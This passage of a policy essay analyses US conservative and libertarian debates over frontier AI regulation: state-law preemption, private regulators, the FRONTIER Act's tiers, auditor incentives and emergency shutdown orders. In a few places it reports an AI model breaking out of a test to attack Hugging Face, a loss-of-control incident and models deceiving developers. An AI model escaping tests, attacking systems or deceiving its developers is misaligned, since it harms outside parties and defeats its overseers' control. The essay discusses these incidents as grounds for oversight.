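Security hawks can favor small government at home. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wants AI companies to police themselves but supports tighter limits on selling chips to China. The two views are consistent if he thinks companies have good reasons to make safe products but no reason to refuse a profitable sale to a rival country. A critic can answer that the officials who run export controls have the same poor incentives as other regulators.

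### The fight over state laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, has divided the right more openly than any other AI issue. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year block on state AI laws into a budget bill without offering federal rules to replace them. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Senator Blackburn of Tennessee worried that the block would override her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the block.

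Republican lawmakers tried again that autumn to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

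An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, acknowledged in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that the authority ultimately lies with Congress. Federal pressure may still have had an effect. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. But Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

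In Utah the administration opposed a member of its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google salesman, proposed a bill much like California's SB 53 that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and that the bill was unfixable. The bill then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Many issues affect a primary, but his record on AI did not prevent him from winning over Republican voters.

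Small-government thinkers have good reasons to side with the states. Fifty legislatures can try different rules and copy the ones that work, and a person or business can leave a state with bad ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia calling the states "laboratories of democracy." A mistaken federal law covers the whole country, and Congress may take decades to correct it. Ball warned 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency," meaning early rules shape what follows. That danger is greatest when there is only one set of rules.

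Advocates of small government also have good reasons to side with Washington over the states. Developers sell the same frontier model everywhere, and building a separate version for each state would make little sense, so they will tend to follow the rules of the strictest large state. California's legislators can therefore end up making rules for Texans who cannot vote them out. The number of state bills also worries companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

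The same group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about 94 percent of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption the group assumes would follow. The estimate is therefore poor evidence of what state laws cost.

These arguments largely concern different kinds of law. States can usefully experiment with how schools or insurers use AI, because most of the results stay within the state. A state that is careless about dangerous models puts the whole country at risk. Fiefia accepts much of this division. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Governors of both parties took a similar position in November, according to PYMNTS's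 *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, likewise want Congress to act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. By this standard, Fiefia's bill dealt partly with a federal matter, but he argues that states stepped in because Congress had done nothing.

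In early December 2026, Congress still had not passed a preemption law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. On November 19 its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the change.

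A federal law that left stricter state rules in force would require developers to obey both. Conservatives who want one light national law would consider that worse than having no federal law.

Supporters of preemption have also had to concede more over time. In 2025 they asked for ten years of preemption without conceding any federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that offered three years as part of a package of federal regulation. By November, the leading bill would have displaced only the weaker state laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that usually opposes tech regulation, had warned in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

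### Whether a limited state role would stay limited

Ball says that the skeptics themselves should propose a role for the state. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, on Hyperdimensional, he gives four reasons:

1. Catastrophes are terrible, and the world would be better with fewer of them.
2. National defense is one of the main reasons for having a state.
3. Companies have weak incentives to prevent damage that far exceeds what they are worth.
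4. The state will get involved anyway once models can serve as weapons.

The first three could justify a state role even if nobody feared a government takeover. The fourth is about strategy. Ball expects national-security agencies to seize control of frontier AI once they understand it, so he wants people who distrust the state to "own the issue" and define a narrow role first. His plan would place private institutions between the government and developers. He describes the aim in Cowen's phrase, "sustainable methods of perpetual interference." He says most libertarians who share his fear deny the risks, which he thinks will "at best" gain them a little time.

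Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the chance of a takeover if skeptics propose nothing, and *q*<sub>1</sub> the chance if Congress adopts a limited role. Let *T* be the harm of a takeover, *s* the safety benefit of the limited role, and *c* its cost. Ball's plan is worthwhile if

(*q*<sub>0</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>)·*T* + *s* > *c*

Suppose a takeover would do 100 units of harm, and the limited role costs 5 units and brings no safety benefit. If the role cuts the chance of a takeover from 30 to 20 percent, it prevents 10 units of expected harm and is worth having. But it may give officials staff, legal powers and a habit of intervening, which could make a takeover more likely. If the chance rises from 30 to 35 percent, the role adds 5 units of expected harm on top of its cost, and it is worthwhile only if its safety benefit is more than 10 units. Ball's first three reasons are grounds for thinking the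 safety benefit is large.

Stout (2026), a free-market legal scholar, gives the most direct libertarian answer in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*. He argues that private verifiers would need government licenses, access to companies' systems and the power to withdraw approval, so state oversight would work through new intermediaries without shrinking. He would rather write clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, consider identity checks for the most dangerous capabilities, and let defensive AI spread widely. His alternative also gives the state a role in managing catastrophic risk, because somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous and enforce the rules. He and Ball differ mainly over whether that role should extend to evaluating whole systems.

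Another objection is that Cowen's formula sets no clear limit on government control. A reader commenting on Ball's essay called the formula "too vague to be meaningful." Cowen wants officials to have some control, but not too much, and his formula doesn't specify how much is too much or who would refuse them more.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic gives each side some support. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball, who joined OpenAI that month, compares it to a drug ban in an imaginary country that has a large drug industry but no drug regulator. When a new drug puts a few patients in the hospital, officials who have never regulated drugs panic and ban it indefinitely. Within weeks, the country goes from almost no rules to extremely strict ones. Ball thinks this happens when nobody has prepared a sensible framework.

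Anthropic had taken catastrophic risk more seriously as a problem for government than any other developer. It had asked for regulation and announced that Mythos was dangerous, and officials then used its warnings against it. This suggests that admitting the danger can lead the government to intervene. However, the episode does not really test Ball's plan, because the voluntary review system in place in June put no new limits on officials. A law requiring a judge's approval might have stopped or at least delayed the order.

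The encryption fight of the 1990s counts against Ball's argument, because industry and privacy advocates won most of what they wanted without designing a permanent role for the state. But frontier AI developers rely on large data centers, which makes them easier for a government to control than encryption developers were.

Recent politics in Washington supports Ball's position. In Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, written a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, he suggested that denying the risks might finally be over as a strategy, because even David Sacks had accepted that models like Mythos need a staggered release. Trump was still calling the risks a hoax in September, but this did little to restrain his own officials, who had by then forced one developer to withdraw its models and persuaded another to limit a release.

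Delaying regulation may still be worthwhile. Suppose moderate rules would cost $10 billion a year, and denying the risks postpones all rules for three years, saving $30 billion. Suppose a panic then produces rules that cost $30 billion a year. If the moderate rules would have survived the panic, the extra $20 billion a year cancels the saving in eighteen months. But if the panic would have replaced them with the same costly rules anyway, the delay still saves $30 billion.

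Faster, Please!'s *Regulate AI now—or else?* accepts that political pressure is rising but argues for staying calm. Cowen himself seems to see some value in delay. He wrote in October that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because later rules may be excessive, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026).

Ball's plan therefore works best if the law that gives officials a role also takes discretion away from them. Londono's proposal to require a judge's approval before any shutdown would do this, and it puts at least one Cato scholar close to Ball's position. A law that only added a new review would leave officials free to use their existing powers whenever they found the review too slow.

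### What Republican voters want

Most Republican voters do not share the libertarian position. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), an October survey of 1,000 likely Georgia voters, 61 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave it to the companies. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favors strong regulation, cites a national finding that almost 80 percent of Republicans want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

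About half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, but Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with China. Populists and security hawks can therefore both claim support from Republican voters.

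Politicians can learn little from polls like these about which rules to write. Respondents to the Georgia question chose between government and self-regulation without being told the drawbacks of either. Someone who wants "more regulation" might mean a reporting duty or a complete ban. Polls also differ on which party benefits from the issue. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage in September, while the national poll in October found that few Americans thought either party was better on AI.

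Even so, strong public interest in AI makes it harder for the industry to quietly get the policies it wants. Olson argued that small groups have the most influence on narrow issues that few other people follow. AI no longer fits that description, as more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

### After the November elections

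Democrats won both houses of Congress. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need four Republican senators to pass an AI law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member votes.

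The hawks are in the strongest position because their policy has bipartisan support and they can attach chip controls to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

Populist Republicans have become more useful to Democrats, who could reach 60 votes in the Senate with a few of them. Wiblin names Hawley, Blackburn and John Kennedy of Louisiana as leaders on the issue. But these senators would have to persuade many more colleagues to override a veto, and Wiblin guesses that this would take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack.

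Supporters of a light national law have lost ground. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and those states will probably pass more of the laws that these conservatives want Congress to displace. Londono still sees an opportunity, because Democrats who want a law must write one that Trump will sign. But Trump could refuse to sign and leave the states free to legislate, the outcome that supporters of preemption most want to avoid.

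Ball and Cowen now face a Congress that is more likely to give the state a role in AI and less inclined to keep that role narrow. But they may find unexpected allies in Democrats, who have a strong reason to limit what this president can do to AI companies, at least until a Democrat is president.

The veto is the best protection available to people who want no new rules. The votes of 34 senators are enough to sustain it, and Republicans will have 44. But it protects companies only from Congress. If Trump blocks every AI bill, he also blocks any bill that would limit his own powers, and the export-control law behind the June order will stay as it is.

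## Rules designed for a government that is not trusted

Someone who distrusts the government can still support a law that leaves officials little room to do harm. Several American laws and bills try to do this. Each must deal with four dangers: officials know too little, they delay anything they could be blamed for, companies shape the rules, and people in power use vague authority arbitrarily.

### Disclosure laws

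The lightest design makes developers describe their precautions but lets them choose what those precautions are. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

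New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows the same plan but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A federal proposal in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add reviews by outside evaluators and regular reports on a developer's overall risks.

Such laws handle most of the dangers well. Officials do not need to know which safeguards work best, and they cannot delay a release because it does not need their approval. A mild form of capture is still possible, because companies write their own frameworks and can word them loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without all the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording, which it had chosen itself, was ambiguous and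 that it had complied. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public.

Disclosure laws are weakest when something goes wrong inside a company. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that part of the definition would not have covered the attack. Another part covers models that deceive their developer, but lawyers could argue about whether it applied. The fines are also small for the largest companies, since a $1 million fine is 0.02 percent of $5 billion in revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups doubt the usual $500 million revenue floor spares them the burden of these laws.

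Neither state law has been in force long enough to show whether it prevents accidents, and evidence from other fields is mixed. After Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in 1998, a well-known study found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent. Later researchers traced the fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures, and found no clear benefit from the grades. Disclosure should also work more easily for restaurants, because diners can read the grades and eat elsewhere. Most potential victims of an AI-assisted attack have no such choice, so disclosure has to work through journalists, insurers, employees and courts.

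### Private regulators in exchange for legal protection

Ball proposed in 2025 to put private regulators between the state and the developers. His plan works as follows.

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private regulators that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. Developers decide whether to join one. The regulator sets standards for safety and security and audits its members once a year.
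3. Victims cannot sue a certified developer for harm that somebody else causes by misusing its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The commission can revoke the license of a negligent regulator. Every developer that the regulator certified then loses its protection.

Ball offers this protection because he thinks lawsuits handle misuse badly. People cannot sue a telephone company when a swindler uses its lines. Only about half of the money that American courts award for injuries reaches the victims, and judges and juries with no expertise would end up writing the first real safety standards for AI. Developers would still be liable for what their models do before release. Ball's example, written more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, was an OpenAI model that escapes a test and defrauds people on the internet.

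The plan deals with ignorance through competition, since several regulators can try different methods and developers can leave a regulator that is slow or foolish. It limits arbitrary power by giving the commission no broad authority to make rules. Developers may flock to the most lenient regulator, so Ball makes them share the penalty. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $50 million a year and the legal protection is worth $500 million a year. The developer should choose a stricter regulator if the lenient one raises the developer's annual chance of losing the protection by more than 10 percentage points.

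That calculation assumes the commission would be willing to act. If one regulator certified three of the five leading developers, revoking that regulator's license would expose two careful companies to lawsuits because of a third company's mistake. Officials might hesitate, as they do with banks they consider too big to fail.

The plan would also remove much of liability's deterrent effect. A certified developer would pay nothing for a catastrophe that a customer caused, so prevention would depend almost entirely on the private regulator's standards. Ball suggests milder versions, in which the protection covers only harm below a limit such as $500 million, or courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise. Ball had a stake in the idea because he was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI.

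### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

A similar but compulsory idea, without the legal protection for developers, reached Congress in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Duties increase with size, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

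| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organization for continuing assessment |

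The annual auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. An independent verification organization is a private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, that judges whether the framework itself is good enough. It reports at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the proposed fixes are adequate.

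The bill's incident rule is broader than California's because it covers a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Under this rule, officials might have heard about OpenAI's June alarm before the attack on Hugging Face. But the staff on call saw no need to stop the test, so they probably would not have thought it serious enough to report.

The bill deals with officials' ignorance by leaving testing methods to competing verifiers and requiring Commerce to revoke a license if the methods become obsolete. Verifiers must still decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. This is very hard because nobody knows how to measure either the benefits or the risk well.

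Officials may raise the thresholds but never lower them, so the rules cannot extend to smaller companies without a new law. However, Ball estimated in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about 400 percent more efficient each year. At anything near that rate, developers will soon be able to match today's most dangerous models with far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and officials could not lower the thresholds to cover them. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill of 2025, which the Energy Department would carry out, is more flexible. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

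The plan is weaker at preventing political control. An under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would license the verifiers, whereas Ball wanted a commission with members chosen by both Congress and the president. An administration could license its friends, though it would first have to publish its licensing rules for public comment, which export controls do not require.

A verifier cannot stop a release, and a developer does not have to follow the verifier's advice. Officials would have almost no options between advice and an emergency shutdown. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known problems early.

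### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Developers would choose and pay their own auditors and verifiers, and a similar arrangement failed badly in finance. Lenders bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Lorica (2026) points out in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that many shaky securities got top grades. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83 percent later lost that rating. Federal licensing did not prevent this and may have made it worse, because government rules pushed many investors to rely on licensed agencies' grades.

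An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence about the cause. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit even when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

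The FRONTIER Act includes only part of this remedy. It bars an annual auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. The under secretary can order a new assessment to check an earlier one. But a verifier that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. Congress could assign verifiers by lottery and pay them from a fee on developers. That would remove the reward for leniency, but it would also stop developers from choosing a verifier that knows their kind of model.

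Lorica favors the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products for more than a century. Manufacturers pay for those tests too, so an audit can be sound even when the audited company pays for it. Insurers founded the laboratory because they lost money when buildings burned down, which gave them a strong reason to notice poor testing. AI verifiers would have no backer with a similar incentive unless insurers or investors came to depend on their reports.

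The bill also gives verifiers mixed incentives. A verifier loses its license if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate fix. This rewards it for listing every conceivable problem, much as fear of blame makes an official overcautious. But a verifier also wants to keep its clients, which gives it a reason to be lenient, and nothing ensures that the two pressures balance. Victims could do little to correct a careless verifier, because they could sue it only for death or serious injury and would have to prove willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence.

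### Too few reviewers

There may also be too few qualified verifiers. Suppose five very large developers each need two reports a year, and a team of experts takes three months to write one. Three teams can write 12 reports a year, enough to cover the ten needed, but if one team loses its license, the other two can write only eight.

The conservative newsletter amuse on X argues that a shortage of verifiers could restrict competition as effectively as a ban. It proposes that Congress make verifiers publish their waiting times and give written reasons for rejecting a developer's safeguards, and that developers be able to take valid test results to a new verifier. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk, because developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after Commerce has licensed one with room for a client, and a late report does not block a release.

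Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, would use government reviewers instead because, he says, outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances for the work. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his American AI Security Act, which he introduced on November 10 with a Republican colleague. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine a covered model before release, which is voluntary under Executive Order 14409. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the agency missed the deadline, they could release the model anyway.

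This removes the problem of who pays the reviewer but puts an intelligence agency in charge of commercial releases. It also depends heavily on the agency's staff. If the NSA could review two models at a time and took 60 days on each, it could review 12 a year. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same staffing problem with a plan for the Commerce Department to test models against a deadline. It adds that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers.

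Automatic approval protects developers better from officials who do nothing than from nervous ones, who can recommend costly changes on the last day. American drug law before 1962 had a similar deadline. The reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the review period. This protected patients, but an official with worse reasons could have used the same method. Deadlines can also make reviewers hurry, as the disputed study of later drug approvals suggests.

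### Amodei's November plan

Dario Amodei would give officials more power than either bill would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, he rejects a general pause but names five principles for a law covering the leading developers. Mynavi News gives the details in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

- Developers assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
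- The government or approved private bodies test and audit models. Officials can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks, if they follow clear procedures.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company, as Amodei had already proposed in September.
- After finishing a much stronger model, a developer waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. An agency can extend the wait.
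- Models above certain levels of ability have to meet matching safety and security standards, and officials can stop training or release if they do not.

Amodei would let states set stricter rules in many areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed every regulation, which is close to the opposite of Ball's bargain.

Anthropic has tried some of this itself. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and is testing a 14-day wait before new models may help build their successors. Anthropic probably means some of what it says, since it gave up six weeks in a close race. But it also leads the industry and would help shape any rules. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A 90-day wait is a quarter to a half of that, though research that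 did not use the new model could continue.

Officials could use the waiting period to avoid blame by delaying, as skeptics expect, so a fixed limit on extensions would help. Congress would also have to define what the wait forbids. Lorica asks whether a program that merely improves part of the training process would count as AI building its successor.

Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, objects in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that officials cannot enforce limits on AI models' abilities until someone works out how to measure them. Until then, a power to block models above a threshold would leave much to the officials' judgment.

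Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who failed to prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. When the bank failed, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved warnings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the legal power to act, but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

The objection most directly about arbitrary power came from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for clear procedures, but a procedure protects companies only if someone other than those officials can enforce it. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, thinks even Amodei's plan is too weak, according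 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### Emergency orders and the courts

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed attempt to limit the government's power to shut down models. It lets the commerce secretary use a four-step process to suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk."

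1. The secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless he states in writing why there is no time.
2. He can then issue a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from that request to decide.
3. To go further, he must issue a final order with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and he can renew it any number of times if he makes a new finding each time.
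4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

This would be a large improvement on the letter that Anthropic received in June. The secretary would have to describe the danger, say what would end the order and inform Congress within three days. Other officials, including the president, could not use a different law to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

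Yet courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so an identical order under the bill could have ended without ordinary court review. The hearing would offer limited protection because the secretary who issued the order, or someone he picked, would conduct it.

The definitions are also loose. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material," and an imminent one must be "present or impending," so a secretary could argue that a model poses a present risk of a disaster that is still years away. The ban on using other laws also has a gap, because it applies only when officials act because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the commerce secretary justified export controls by citing possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same.

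Londono's proposal, that a judge approve any shutdown beforehand, would close much of this gap but might delay an urgent shutdown by hours. One compromise is to copy American surveillance law, which lets the attorney general authorize emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately but requires an application to a special court within seven days. Under the same rule for AI, officials could act immediately but would have to apply to a judge long before the 45 days were over. Judges may defer too much to officials, though. Up to 2012, the surveillance court had rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications, although officials also withdrew or rewrote some weak ones.

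### Expiry dates

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would expire, but the act has no expiry date of its own. An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a law it might otherwise forget, and requires those who want to keep the power to justify it. Congress has sometimes let powers expire, as it did in March 2020, when several surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act lapsed and it did not renew them.

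The history of export controls, however, shows that an expiry date is a weak limit if officials can get the same power from another law. The main statute behind the controls expired in 2001, and Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. In between, presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency over the lapse itself and renewing the declaration every year.

### A government too weak to act

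Safeguards that slow bad officials also slow good ones. If terrorists were using a stolen model to build a biological weapon, 30 days of notice and hearings could be fatal, and so could a rule that let the release go ahead because the NSA was short of staff. If the government has to prove its case before it can inspect a company, it may never get the evidence it needs.

Part of the answer is that the government can know about a danger without having power over a company. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would avoid any new regulatory apparatus that officials or companies are likely to misuse, but they want the government to learn more about automated AI research and get better at responding to it. Reporting duties, skilled testers and secure facilities give officials little to abuse, and they help a judge rule quickly when officials ask to stop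 something.

How much power officials should have to stop an AI developer depends on how quickly a disaster could unfold and whether anyone could reverse it, not just on how much they know. A fault in a model that runs on its developer's servers usually leaves time for a judge to rule before officials act, but theft or publication of the model's weights does not. Even a strict skeptic has reason to accept action before a hearing in those cases, provided that a court reviews it within days and the official has to justify it in writing.
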